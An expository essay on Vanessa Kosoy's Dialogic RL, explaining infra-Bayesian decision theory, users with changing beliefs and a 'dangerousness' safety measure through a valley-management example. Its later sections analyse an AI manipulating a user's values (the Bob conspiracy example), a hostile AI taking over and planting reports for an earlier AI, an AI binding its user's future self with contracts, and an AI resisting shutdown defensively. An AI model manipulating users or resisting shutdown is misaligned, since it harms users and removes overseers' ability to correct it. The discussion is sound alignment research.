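The difference matters when somebody responds to the program itself. Suppose a neighbour controls a sluice on the valley's stream and dislikes herbicide. Each spring she reads the AI's program, and she opens the sluice only if the program will not spray the invasive plants that summer. The AI finds out in autumn whether the water came. Water is worth 10 to the valley and spraying is worth 1:

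| What the AI does | Neighbour expects no spraying and opens the sluice | Neighbour expects spraying and keeps it shut |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains | 10 | 0 |
| Sprays | 11 | 1 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. This version comes from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). An agent can take a closed box, or the closed box plus a visible dollar. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the dollar, and nothing otherwise.

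By summer the neighbour has made her decision, and spraying adds 1 either way. If the AI assigns the water probability p and treats p as fixed, refraining is worth 10p and spraying is worth 10p + 1, so it sprays whatever p is. The neighbour predicts this when she reads the program, so the valley gets 1 instead of 10. The user avoids this mistake by comparing programs, since a program that refrains gets 10 and one that sprays gets 1. The user doesn't need an opinion about what a refraining program would gain by spraying, because such a program never sprays.

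An AI could also learn from experience that dry summers go with spraying, and that would be enough here, but not if the neighbour tossed a coin each spring. On heads, she asks to graze her cattle in the valley, which would mean a loss of 0.1. On tails, she sends water worth 1, but only if she has read the AI's program and found that it would have agreed on heads. (The numbers come from an example by Kosoy.) An ordinary hypothesis in reinforcement learning gives the probability of the next observation based on the history so far and the AI's next action, so after tails it must give a single probability of water. The user's belief involves two probabilities, 1 if the AI would have agreed on heads and 0 if it would have refused, and nothing the AI does after tails determines which one applies.

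### An adversary who guesses the policy

Kosoy's solution starts from the user's beliefs about programs. Let Π be the set of policies the AI could follow, A its actions and O its observations. The user's beliefs are a map

β : Π → Δ(A × O)^ω,

which gives each policy a probability distribution over endless histories of actions and observations. Kosoy requires only that β(π) be consistent with π, so that it gives no probability to histories in which the AI departs from π. In the sluice example, β gives the refraining policy a history with water and no spraying, and the spraying policy a history with spraying and no water.

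The AI cannot use this map as an ordinary hypothesis, so Kosoy turns it into an incomplete model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2018), which announced a paper by Kosoy, defines incomplete models as convex sets of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. "The stream is full with a probability of at least 60 per cent" is one such model. It fits many distributions and does not assign probabilities to them. An AI with such models can hold a true belief about the world without being able to describe all of it, which makes the realizability assumption easier to satisfy.

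Since the model gives no odds, the AI picks the policy whose worst case is best. Kosoy describes this as a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law, who always picks the possibility that is worst for the AI. If the world fits one of the AI's models, and its collection of models is learnable, then in the long run the AI is guaranteed to earn at least the worst-case value of that model.

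For an AI that does not randomize, the translation has three steps:

1. Murphy guesses which policy the AI follows. The AI does not see the guess.
2. The world behaves as the user believes it would under the guessed policy.
3. If the AI ever does something the guessed policy would not do, it enters a state of maximal reward and stays there for ever. Kosoy calls this state "Nirvana".

Give Nirvana a value of 100 in the sluice example. The game then looks like this:

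| The AI's policy | Murphy guesses "refrain" | Murphy guesses "spray" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Spray | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Murphy wants the AI to do badly, so he always guesses its actual policy, which keeps it from reaching Nirvana. The worst cases are then 10 for refraining and 1 for spraying, so the AI refrains. Without Nirvana, they would be 0 for refraining and 1 for spraying, and the same cautious rule would lead the AI to spray. In general, if Murphy always does best by guessing correctly, the worst case for a policy π is the expected reward under β(π), and the AI ranks policies exactly as the user would when choosing a program.

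Murphy may still prefer a wrong guess if the AI takes too long to expose it. Suppose a right guess gives the AI 0.8 a year, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a wrong guess gives it nothing for three years and then Nirvana, at 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wrong guess is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 to the AI on the same scale, so Murphy prefers it and the AI undervalues its policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the wrong guess is worth 0.97, so Murphy guesses right. A fixed delay makes no difference in the long-run limit that Kosoy uses to define success.

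### When the choice counts as made

The map β depends on when the user thinks of the program as chosen, and the AI adopts the user's answer. Before the neighbour tosses her coin, a program that agrees to the grazing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and one that refuses is worth 0. If the user thinks of the program as chosen before the toss, the beliefs the AI takes from the user lead it to let the cattle in, even after the coin has come up heads and it has nothing left to gain. If the user thinks of the program as chosen after heads, agreeing is worth −0.1 and refusing is worth 0, so the AI refuses.

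Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it follows the plan that looked best before some piece of information arrived. Kosoy claims that the AI inherits the user's degree of updatelessness because it uses the same point of precommitment. The construction does not determine which point is right. Suppose the user thinks they install the program in June, after the neighbour has decided about the sluice, and gives the water a probability of one half under either program. Refraining is then worth 5 and spraying 6, so the AI sprays. If the neighbour had predicted in spring what the user would install, the user's beliefs were wrong and the AI has inherited the error.

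Kosoy allows either party to do the translating. The AI could explain the game with Murphy to the user, who would then answer in the AI's terms. Or the AI could ask about counterfactuals in the user's own terms, such as "What would you expect if you installed this program?", and convert the answers itself. The second approach looks easier for the user, but there are too many programs to ask about each one. If the AI observes whether the stream is full or dry before each of five yearly decisions, it can face 62 situations. With two possible actions in each, there are 2^62 policies, or more than four billion billion. In practice, the user could have beliefs only about broad features of a program, such as whether it ever sprays.

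Vague beliefs fit the scheme more easily. If the user can say only that the neighbour would open the sluice for a refraining program with a probability between 60 and 90 per cent, Murphy also chooses the probability. He picks 60 per cent, which makes refraining worth 6. This kind of caution can do worse when the danger is rare, as Aryal and colleagues found in a simulated choice between two options, where the one with the higher reward sometimes carried a risk of losing 1,000. They compared an agent that prepared for the worst with one that used ordinary probabilities and assumed that 1 per cent of the simulated worlds carried the risk. When that assumption was correct, the ordinary agent's median regret was 0.4, against 39.6 for the cautious agent. When 99 per cent of the worlds carried the risk, the ordinary agent's median regret was about 610, against 9.6 for the cautious agent.

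An AI that randomizes causes a different difficulty, because one action cannot prove a guess about probabilities wrong. Kosoy handles this with a statistical test in the form of a bet. Each time the AI sprays, an imaginary gambler loses 1, and each time it refrains, the gambler wins 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of refraining that Murphy guessed. If p is accurate, the gambler's average gain is zero. If Murphy keeps guessing one half and the AI always refrains, the gambler wins 1 every year, and the total grows without limit. The AI has a family of models, each with a different limit on how much the gambler can win before the guesses count as wrong.

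### Whether the imaginary reward is needed

One commenter in the thread found Nirvana distasteful because it resembled a proof by contradiction, and said that almost everything worth doing could probably be done more naturally without it. The comparison is apt, since the construction supposes that the guess was wrong only to ensure that the supposition never matters. Kosoy was not sure she liked Nirvana either, but she did not think it was that bad, and said she would be interested in a solution that avoided it.

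Other critics pressed the point harder in discussions of Newcomb's problem. The problem already specifies the payoff when the prediction is wrong. A valley that the AI leaves alone and the neighbour leaves dry, for example, is worth 0. They asked why a modeller would replace that 0 with an enormous reward to make the case drop out, rather than just cross the case out. Aryal and colleagues do more or less this. Their agent evaluates each policy by the beliefs attached to that policy, with no Nirvana, and it made the best choice throughout their simulations. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α, so the agent should switch from two boxes to one when α passes 0.55, and it did. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

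Kosoy's answer to the critics is mostly about learning. An agent does not start out knowing that a predictor exists, but it can learn this using her models. If the AI refrains, finds the stream dry and does not arrive in Nirvana, the model was false and the AI moves on to its other hypotheses. She also denies that "what if the prediction had been wrong?" has one correct answer for every observer. A wrong prediction leads to Nirvana from the AI's point of view and to a reward of 0 from the predictor's. The question is undefined for an outsider who takes the predictor to be perfect. An outside observer can check how much reward the agent learns to collect.

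Kosoy and others later developed incomplete models into a broader theory called infra-Bayesianism. She has since said that its more general versions don't need Nirvana, because the probabilities can vanish when the AI departs from the guess. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, which draws on one of her lectures, works this out. It uses "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that they may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as an AI spraying when a perfect predictor foresaw that it would not.

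The new version scores outcomes by loss, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and Murphy tries to make the expected loss as high as possible. In the sluice example, dividing the shortfall from 11 by 11 gives a loss of 0.09 for refraining with water and 0.91 for spraying without it. If Murphy guesses wrong, all the probability is missing, so the expected loss is 0. Murphy therefore guesses right, and the AI refrains. The change, which Kosoy calls a detail, removes the invented state. This meets the commenter's complaint about as far as the mathematics allows, but a contradiction still counts as the best possible outcome for the AI.

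### Guesses that nobody tests

Both versions depend on the AI having a chance to disprove a wrong guess. Suppose the AI can see the stream before it decides whether to spray, and the neighbour opens the sluice only if the program would refrain on seeing the stream full. The best program sprays if the stream is dry and refrains if it is full. The user correctly believes that this program gets 10. But Murphy can guess that the AI would spray in both cases. The stream then stays dry, the AI sprays as predicted, and it gets 1. Because the AI never sees a full stream, it can't show that the guess was wrong. The best program's worst case is therefore 1, the same as for a program that always sprays, so the AI has no reason to prefer the program that the user rightly thinks is ten times better.

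*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a condition, called pseudocausality, that rules out such cases. Roughly, a worse policy must differ from the best one in some situation that an AI following the worse policy might reach. The paper also states a theorem that, when the condition holds, policies that are optimal in the long run for the translated model are also optimal for the original problem.

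A little noise can restore the condition. If the neighbour opens the sluice by mistake one year in ten, even for a program that would spray, the chance that Murphy's wrong guess goes untested for twenty years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and it keeps falling as the years pass. Over enough years, the AI does best by refraining whenever the stream is full. Kosoy leans towards thinking that an agent should not be expected to succeed without such noise, though she calls this debatable. A learning agent has to abandon a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and she suspects that no such agent could also keep following a plan made for a situation it believes can never arise.

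## Users whose beliefs and values change during the dialogue

Kosoy's standard for judging the AI takes the user's beliefs as given, but users change their minds during a long dialogue. The standard still works for a Bayesian user, who changes a belief only in response to evidence and by exactly as much as the rules of probability require. Suppose such a user is 75 per cent sure that "wild" means untouched, and expects a report on the valley's history to move this figure to either 95 or 15 per cent. The user must then give the move to 95 a probability of 0.75, because 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 15 = 75. An AI that knows all the user's beliefs before the report can work out what the user should believe after it.

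Kosoy discusses users she calls fickle, whose changes of mind do not follow from evidence in any way the AI could reconstruct. Suppose the user is 75 per cent sure of "untouched" in June and 25 per cent sure in September, and has learned nothing in between. With the same rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 as before, leaving the valley alone is worth 0.7 by the June beliefs and 0.3 by the September beliefs. Regret has no single value, because the user no longer has a single set of beliefs. If the AI leaves the valley alone, its regret is 0 by the June beliefs and 0.4 by the September beliefs. If it restocks, these figures are swapped. Averaging the beliefs does not help, because at 50 per cent both actions are worth 0.5 and regret is 0 whichever the AI chooses.

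Kosoy's rule of using the later answer tells the AI what to do once the user has changed. But if later answers also determine how well the AI has done, the AI scores higher by making the user easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this incentive. In one of its examples, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's opinion at that step, an AI that plans more than two steps ahead gets the highest score by converting him.

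Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for users who have two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the AI can get more reward per step on average from the changed user than from the unchanged one, changing the user becomes the best policy once the AI plans far enough ahead. Kosoy defines success in the limit of very long planning, where this incentive is strongest.

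### A game among the user's successive states

Economists have long studied a similar problem with preferences. Someone who decides at night to get up at six, but in the morning prefers to sleep, is dynamically inconsistent because the later self will not carry out the earlier self's plan. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* traces the subject to a 1955 paper by Strotz, who suggested that people choose only plans that their later selves will follow.

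Such preferences undermine the usual method of planning, which works backwards by finding the best last step, then the best step before it, and so on. This method relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at every later point. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, point out that the principle fails for a time-inconsistent agent, whose values at different times have no natural recursive relationship. They instead treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, as does *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). *Variance strikes back* (2025) defines this "intrapersonal" equilibrium as a strategy that no self wants to deviate from, given that later selves will follow it.

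Kosoy extends the idea from inconsistent preferences to inconsistent beliefs. She assigns a separate player to every possible history h, which is everything the AI has done and observed up to some moment. Player h chooses only the AI's next action after h, and judges the outcome by the user's beliefs and reward function at that point. The user in June and the user in September are therefore different players, as are a September user who has read a report and one who has not. The players' choices together make up the AI's policy.

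The beliefs are about what Kosoy calls realities. A reality includes the facts about the valley, a reward function for every player, and the way the user's beliefs will develop. A player can therefore be unsure of its own reward function and have opinions about what later players will believe.

To define regret, let Q_h(a) be the reward that player h expects if the AI takes action a now and follows the equilibrium policy afterwards. Let V_h be the highest value of Q_h(a) over all actions, and a_h the action the AI actually takes. The Bellman error is the amount that player h expects to lose by this choice:

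ε_h = V_h − Q_h(a_h).

The regret is the sum of these errors over the histories that occurred, so players whose histories never occurred add nothing to it. In equilibrium, every error is zero.

For a consistent user, this gives the usual result. Suppose the best plan for the valley is worth 0.9. In June the AI makes a mistake that lowers the best achievable value to 0.8, and in September it makes another that lowers it to 0.5. The errors of 0.1 and 0.3 add up to 0.4, which is the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. Kosoy notes that her version of regret equals the earlier, subjective regret in any given reality if the user updates by Bayes' theorem or if the user's beliefs never change.

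The definition also works for a user whose beliefs change. If the AI chooses separately for the summer and the winter, and leaves the valley alone in June, when the user is 75 per cent sure of "untouched", the June player's error is zero. If the AI leaves it alone again in September, the September player expects 0.3 from that choice and 0.7 from restocking, so the error is 0.4. The AI avoids regret by acting on the beliefs the user has at the time of each decision.

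The AI does not know the user's beliefs at the start, so Kosoy averages the regret over an "ur-prior", the AI's own initial probabilities for the different realities. This average agrees with the earlier standard for a Bayesian user if the ur-prior assumes the user is calibrated, meaning that things the user calls 75 per cent likely turn out true 75 per cent of the time. The new standard does not need that assumption in general, but it does need realizability, because the bound gives no guarantee for an AI that cannot represent the user's actual beliefs.

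### Learning about one's values and losing them

Because players have both reward functions and beliefs about them, Kosoy can distinguish two kinds of change. She calls a change in the user's values legitimate if the user's beliefs about their own reward function improve, and illegitimate if the reward function itself changes. For example, the change is legitimate if a user walks through the valley and realizes that they never cared about footpaths, but illegitimate if a user who cared about solitude comes to care about cable cars instead after a year of advertisements.

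The AI can treat changes in beliefs and changes in values differently without a separate rule for each. Each player judges the future by its own reward function but hands the next decision to a successor. A successor with the same goals and better information will make better choices by the present player's standard, so the AI has a reason to help the user learn. A successor with different goals will probably make worse choices, so the AI has a reason to prevent changes in the user's goals, including any that its own questions might cause. The AI therefore has no incentive to convert Bob, because the Bob who makes the first decision places no value on the later Bob's enjoyment.

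The same reasoning determines when the AI should wait. Suppose the June user is 75 per cent sure of "untouched" and the AI must do something irreversible, either now or in September. Acting now is worth 0.7. Waiting costs 0.05. If the user learns by September which meaning is right, the AI will take the matching action and earn 0.9. If the user's view merely drifts, so that the September user is equally likely to favour either action, the June user expects the average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5. Let q be the probability that the June user gives to learning. Waiting is better if

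0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) − 0.05 > 0.7,

which means q must be above 0.625. At q = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.77. At q = 0.5, it is worth 0.65, and the AI should act in June. The threshold depends on how harmful the drift would be. If a drifting user would always end up favouring the action that the June user considers worse, drift would yield 0.3 and q would have to exceed 0.75.

The AI can also try to raise q. Suppose the user puts q at 0.6, so that waiting is worth only 0.69, but a soil survey costing 0.02 would raise q to 0.8. Waiting with the survey is worth 0.75, so the AI should order the survey and wait. For the same reason, if the AI can continue the conversation in two ways, and the user thinks one will clarify matters while the other will only persuade, the AI should choose the first.

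Kosoy concludes that Dialogic RL no longer needs a separate mechanism for obtaining committed answers before irreversible actions, because the AI can already use the user's present opinion of their future judgement to decide whether to wait. Sometimes the AI can avoid the delay by predicting the user's later beliefs from their current ones, updated with what the AI has observed.

### Forecasting what the user will eventually say

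Other alignment schemes rely much more on prediction. An AI might forecast what the user would write about the valley after ten years of study, and treat the forecast as the answer. Kosoy interprets one step of iterated distillation and amplification this way. In that scheme, developers repeatedly train an AI to quickly give the answers a person would reach with more time and help.

Kosoy objects that someone other than the user may write the report. In some of the futures the AI considers, a hostile AI may have taken over. If the hostile AI knows that an earlier AI is trying to predict the user's report, it can write one designed to influence that earlier AI. By following the instructions in this report, the earlier AI might bring the hostile AI into existence.

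One precaution is to forecast what the user would write if nobody acted on the forecast, so that the prediction can't fulfil itself. Kosoy replies that a hostile AI could still arise for unrelated reasons. Another precaution is to shorten the period that the AI has to forecast. Suppose a hostile AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking over each year. A forecast ten years ahead then has an almost 10 per cent chance of containing the hostile AI's work, and a forecast one week ahead has a chance of about 0.02 per cent. But ten years of thought would take more than 500 one-week steps, and if each carries its own risk, the total is again almost 10 per cent. The developers can reduce this total only by fitting more thinking into less time. Kosoy considers some risk unavoidable because developers will probably build an aligned AI when others can already build competing systems.

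Dialogic RL may also forecast the user's later beliefs, but it uses the user's present beliefs to judge the value of following them. Suppose the user thinks there is a one in ten chance that a hostile AI would write the report of those later beliefs, and that following such a report would be worth −10. Following an honest report would be worth 0.9. Following the forecast is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.19, so the AI does better by acting now, which is worth 0.7. It can also look for safer ways to learn, such as forecasting only the next week. Kosoy says that the AI automatically takes the threat into account if the user is aware of it.

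This protection depends on how aware the user is of the threat. A user who puts the danger at one in a thousand would value the same forecast at about 0.89, and the AI would follow it. If the true chance is one in ten, the AI takes that risk with the user's approval. Kosoy's claim is convincing as a comparison, since a pure forecaster has no way to account for such a suspicion, but she does not show that ordinary users would have the right suspicions. She does not give these numbers or state this limitation, though both follow from her condition that the user be aware of the threat.

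### Who decides what counts as learning

The waiting example has the same weakness, because q is the user's own forecast of how they will change, and the AI's regret does not depend on whether that forecast is right. This objection to Kosoy's scheme follows from her definitions, though no one appears to have published it. If the user says 0.8 and the true figure is 0.4, the AI waits, expecting 0.77, but gets 0.61 on average, less than the 0.7 it could have had by acting in June. If a modest user says 0.5 and the true figure is 0.9, the AI acts at once and gets 0.7, although waiting would have been worth 0.81. It also takes an irreversible decision away from a later user who would probably have known better.

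An AI could correct the user's forecast if it could tell from the outside which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the mathematical structure of a problem is always enough to determine this. They keep the numbers in Bob's example but change the story, and in some versions the influence seems desirable. Someone who dreads swimming lessons and later loves them, for example, could have the same reward functions as Bob. Their model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in one "cognitive state", and Kosoy's contains more than this. If the swimmer always valued being in the water and was only wrong about what it was like, Kosoy can call the change legitimate. But the swimmer may behave the same way if the lessons created the taste. The AI would have to rely on what the user believes about the difference between discovering a taste and acquiring one, and most people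 have no settled opinion about that.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines moral judgements that shift over time. It counts a change as relevant if the later judgements reflect well-formed preferences, and raises the possibility of ignoring it if the person has stopped deliberating over all the information presented. The two cases call for different methods. Giving some answers more weight than others could suit a legitimate change, while training that tolerates random errors could suit unstable answers. To choose between them, an AI's developers have to understand what caused the change, and a user's forecast of how their views will change does not explain the cause.

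Even a single conversation may not reveal one definite set of beliefs. Kosoy acknowledges that the answers to many pairs of ordinary, unmanipulative questions might depend on the order in which the AI asks them. She argues that when a user's beliefs are incoherent in this way, any of the equally plausible interpretations should be good enough. This is reasonable where the interpretations lead to similar actions. But suppose the user is 75 per cent sure of "untouched" if the AI asks about footpaths first, and 25 per cent sure if it asks about native flowers first. The order of the questions would then determine whether the AI restocks the valley, and the user had no definite belief beforehand against which to judge either order.

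A different objection is that people may welcome a real change in what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes models in which preferences change only because people learn what they wanted all along. Such models don't address how to help someone whose informed preferences change through drift, choice or personal transformation. Kosoy allows for real changes of value but classes them all as illegitimate. An AI that followed her definition strictly might discourage a user from volunteering at the valley's nature school, because people who teach there come to care more about children and less about solitude.

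She does not discuss this case in her notes, but she could reply that the present user's reward function may itself assign value to growth, or to having later decisions made by whoever the user has become. The AI would then allow the change because the present user wants it to. This helps only users who already have such a wish, and it gives the earlier self a veto over the later one.

### Users who were manipulated before they met the AI

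*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want. Kosoy's regret measure distinguishes the two if the AI does the shaping. Suppose the user is 75 per cent sure of "untouched" in June, and in July the AI talks them into restocking. The June player values restocking at 0.3 instead of 0.7, so if the AI began the persuasion in June, that choice has a Bellman error of 0.4, which remains even if the user is delighted in July.

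The case is different if a seller of native plants persuaded the user in May, before the user installed the AI. The user is now 95 per cent sure that "wild" means full of native species, and values restocking at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The AI restocks the valley, every error is zero, and there is no earlier player who could object.

The criticism here applies work by Carroll and colleagues, who were not writing about Kosoy. They compare eight ways of defining alignment for users who change, and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One definition judges everything by the user's initial reward function. If a user, Bob, starts out disliking conspiracy theories, this definition protects him from being drawn into them. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and draws him back in if he loses interest.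 Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because once locked in, he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

Kosoy's game treats Bob as follows, assuming that he is always certain of his current values:

| Whose opinion counts | Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories | Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment, for that moment only | AI converts him | AI keeps him converted |
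| Bob at the start | AI leaves him alone | AI keeps him converted, and reconverts him if he loses interest |
| Bob at each decision, for the whole future (Kosoy) | AI leaves him alone | AI keeps him converted, but stops if he loses interest |

The last row is an inference from Kosoy's definition. It is the best of the three because a change of heart is enough to free Bob. But the AI works against that change while the converted Bob is in charge, since doing nothing would let him return to his old self.

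If the user thinks there is some chance that the seller misled them, the AI has a reason to arrange a meeting with an independent botanist, because the user will expect to learn something from it. Kosoy's formal language includes corruption, so the AI can also ask directly how likely the user thinks it is that someone has manipulated them. The answer will be less useful the more successful the manipulation was.

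### Players who do not trust each other

An equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A game may have several equilibria, including some that are bad for everyone. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who wants to work hard but stays up late because he does not believe that resting would get his later selves to work. The article also gives a formal example in which all the selves share one reward function and predict each other correctly, yet repeat a poor action because each expects its successors to punish any departure from it.

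Kosoy considered this danger in an earlier sketch, in which the user has a different reward function in every state of the world. She pointed out that if all the players have the same reward function, the equilibrium condition becomes Bellman's equation, which guarantees the best overall result. This is compatible with the article's claim because the article tests each self's choice only on the history that actually occurs, so empty threats can sustain the pattern. Subgame perfection, which requires sensible choices after every possible history, would remove these threats, as the article explains.

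When the players' goals conflict, subgame perfection does not rule out a policy that every player likes less than another. Suppose weeding the valley lowers the user's utility by 1 in the year of the work and raises it by 1.5 a year later. The user discounts by a factor of 0.9 a year and also always gives every future year half weight. Weeding once is then worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ −0.33 to the user in the year of the decision. If no later player will weed, the AI should not weed now, so never weeding is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is to weed every year, but to stop for good if a year is missed. Each year's user then gains 1.25 by continuing rather than stopping. Every Bellman error is zero in both equilibria, so an AI that never weeded would meet Kosoy's standard, even though each of the user's successive selves would have preferred weeding every year.

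This example is not from the literature. Kosoy's notes give no rule for choosing among equilibria. *Time Consistent Discounting* proves that at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium exists for a class of agents whose way of discounting the future changes over time. The paper adds that whether an agent should play such an equilibrium is not always philosophically clear.

Conflicting players may also obstruct each other. The person who wants to get up at six can put several alarm clocks around the room, making the morning worse for the self who wants to sleep. An AI that acts for the June user might similarly sign a contract with heavy penalties for restocking, because it expects the September user to want to restock. Kosoy's standard would count this as good service to the June user if the contract is cheap enough. The AI would then serve the September user faithfully, but it would already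 have used the summer to limit what that user can ask for.

Kosoy has since taken a different approach. In *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, she informally proposes an AI that infers what the user is trying to achieve and pursues it more capably than the user could. The AI uses only the user's past from before it begins to influence them, so it has no incentive to modify the user. She starts by assuming that the user is a single agent with one set of goals. If people turn out to be dynamically inconsistent, she writes, the theory may need an extension, or the problem may solve itself through superrationality, in which agents who reason alike cooperate because each expects the others to reach the same conclusion.

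Superrational users would all weed the valley, since each would see that either everyone weeds or no one does. It is less clear what a superrational June user and September user would do if they disagreed about what the valley is for. And the plant seller's visit in May is part of the user's past, so the AI would still have to recognize that what the seller said gave the user false beliefs and isn't evidence of the user's goals.

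## Staying safe when the AI cannot model the user

Kosoy's regret bound limits the AI's average regret, weighted by the AI's own initial probabilities, so it protects a user only if the AI initially gave that user's beliefs a reasonable probability. Suppose a proof shows that the average regret is at most 0.01, where the worst possible regret is 1. If the AI gave the user's actual beliefs a probability of 0.1, its regret with this user is at most 0.1, because a larger regret would by itself push the average above 0.01. If the probability was 0.001, the limit is 10, which adds no protection because regret can't exceed 1. An AI whose hypotheses are too simple to represent the user's beliefs gives them a probability of zero, so the bound doesn't limit its regret with this user.

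The AI will usually be unable to model the user if Steven Byrnes (2021) is right, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, that realizability is impossible in complex real environments. One of his reasons is that a full description of the world would have to include the computer running the AI. A user's beliefs raise a similar difficulty in Dialogic RL because they include beliefs about what the AI will do. Incomplete models help a little, because an AI can learn that the user probably dislikes drainage without learning everything else the user thinks. Kosoy accepts that incomplete models may not be enough.

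Kosoy expects the danger to be greatest from an AI of middling ability. Suppose an invasive reed is spreading through the valley's wet meadows. A weak AI can only recommend seed mixtures, so its mistakes do little harm. A very capable one may understand the user well enough to know that they would never give up the meadows to get rid of the reed. An AI between the two can dig ditches and run pumps but represents "wild" as a count of native plants. It drains the meadows to kill the reed, and the peat dries out permanently. A guarantee that holds only for an AI able to model its user is, in her phrase, "not robust to scaling down".

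### Dangerousness

Kosoy therefore adds a second requirement, which must hold together with the regret bound. The AI must not fail catastrophically in any world where the baseline policy is fairly safe, most questions are fairly safe, and people's beliefs do not change too fast. This applies whether or not the AI can represent the user's beliefs. She does not require the AI to find the best policy in all these worlds, because no learner can do well in every possible world.

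To define catastrophic failure, take some event S that the AI can observe, and compare two policies. The policy π_base→S follows the baseline until S happens and then switches to whatever is best by the user's beliefs. The policy π_learn→S lets the AI run until S and then makes the same switch. The S-dangerousness of the AI is the difference in expected utility:

D_S = E[U(π_base→S)] − E[U(π_learn→S)].

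If D_S is zero or negative, running the AI until S is no worse than following the baseline until S.

Let S be the arrival of a better AI, which takes over the valley and manages it as well as anyone could. Until then, the baseline is to do nothing. With invented numbers:

| What happens until the better AI arrives | Expected utility | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: nobody intervenes | 0.8 | 0 |
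| The AI drains the meadows, irreversibly | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The AI restocks with native species, reversibly | 0.82 | −0.02 |

The event S is needed because an AI could leave the present unharmed while destroying opportunities that a later and better AI would have used. Suppose that if nobody ever intervened, the reed would slowly take over and the valley would be worth 0.3, the same as if it had been drained. Comparing drainage with doing nothing forever would then show no loss. The loss appears only in the comparison with S, because the better AI could have saved the meadows if they had not been drained.

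Kosoy wants to limit dangerousness for all such events, since nobody knows in advance which one will matter. If a better AI arrived next week, while the restocked ground was still bare, the valley might be worth only 0.79, which would make the dangerousness 0.01. The limit allows the AI to cause small temporary losses like this one, but not a large loss that it would need time to repair.

For a user with stable beliefs, dangerousness can also be calculated by adding up the losses at each step before S. The loss at a step is the value of following the baseline from then until S, minus the value of taking the AI's action first and following the baseline afterwards. If the first drainage ditch lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.6 and the second lowers it to 0.3, the losses are 0.2 and 0.3, so the dangerousness is 0.5. These losses are Bellman errors again, so Kosoy can extend the definition to users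 who change their minds as she did for regret, by judging each step by what the user believes and wants at that moment.

### Learning from a random sample of questions

An AI can always achieve zero dangerousness by following the baseline forever. Helping a user it may be unable to represent is harder, but Kosoy argues that random questions could make this possible.

She treats the user's beliefs as a list that pairs every question with an answer. The AI draws questions at random from a fixed collection and checks whether it can predict the user's replies. Suppose its prediction method is wrong about more than 5 per cent of the collection. The chance that it would still get 100 random questions right is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A run of 100 correct predictions is therefore strong evidence that the method works for at least 95 per cent of the collection. This calculation doesn't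 use the AI's prior probability of meeting such a user, so a bad prior cannot make it wrong. It does assume that the AI chose the method before hearing the answers. If the AI instead picks the most successful of a thousand methods afterwards, it needs about 235 questions for the same confidence.

The AI then takes only actions that this evidence shows to be safe. If it never finds a method for predicting the answers, it may have no useful plan, but it can keep following the baseline.

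The argument applies to the collection as a whole, not to each question. If one question in fifty is about drainage, an AI could get every drainage question wrong and still be right about 98 per cent of the collection. It could sample drainage questions separately, but only if it already knew that mistakes about drainage would be serious. The check covers only what the user says, so if the user always misreads "free of human influence" in the same way, the AI can predict every answer without knowing what the user meant. The answers also have to stay the same for as long as the AI relies on them, which Kosoy admits is probably unrealistic.

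### An attempt to shut the AI down

Kosoy relates dangerousness to corrigibility, which usually means that an AI does not resist its designers' attempts to modify it or turn it off. If the user tries to shut the AI down, it can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without doing irreversible damage, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible to the user so that the attempts stop. Complying is the baseline, and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown.

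Suppose the developers have proved that dangerousness never exceeds 0.05. If each day of defensive resistance adds 0.01 by the user's beliefs, the AI can resist for at most five days. Offensive resistance might add 0.5, so the proof rules it out. Kosoy concludes that an AI with low dangerousness would at most resist defensively for a short time and then comply. She thinks this is much better than CIRL, which guarantees nothing when the human's reward is outside the robot's hypotheses. The result depends on the user's beliefs, so an AI that refuses to shut down can have low dangerousness if someone has persuaded the user that a shutdown would be a disaster.

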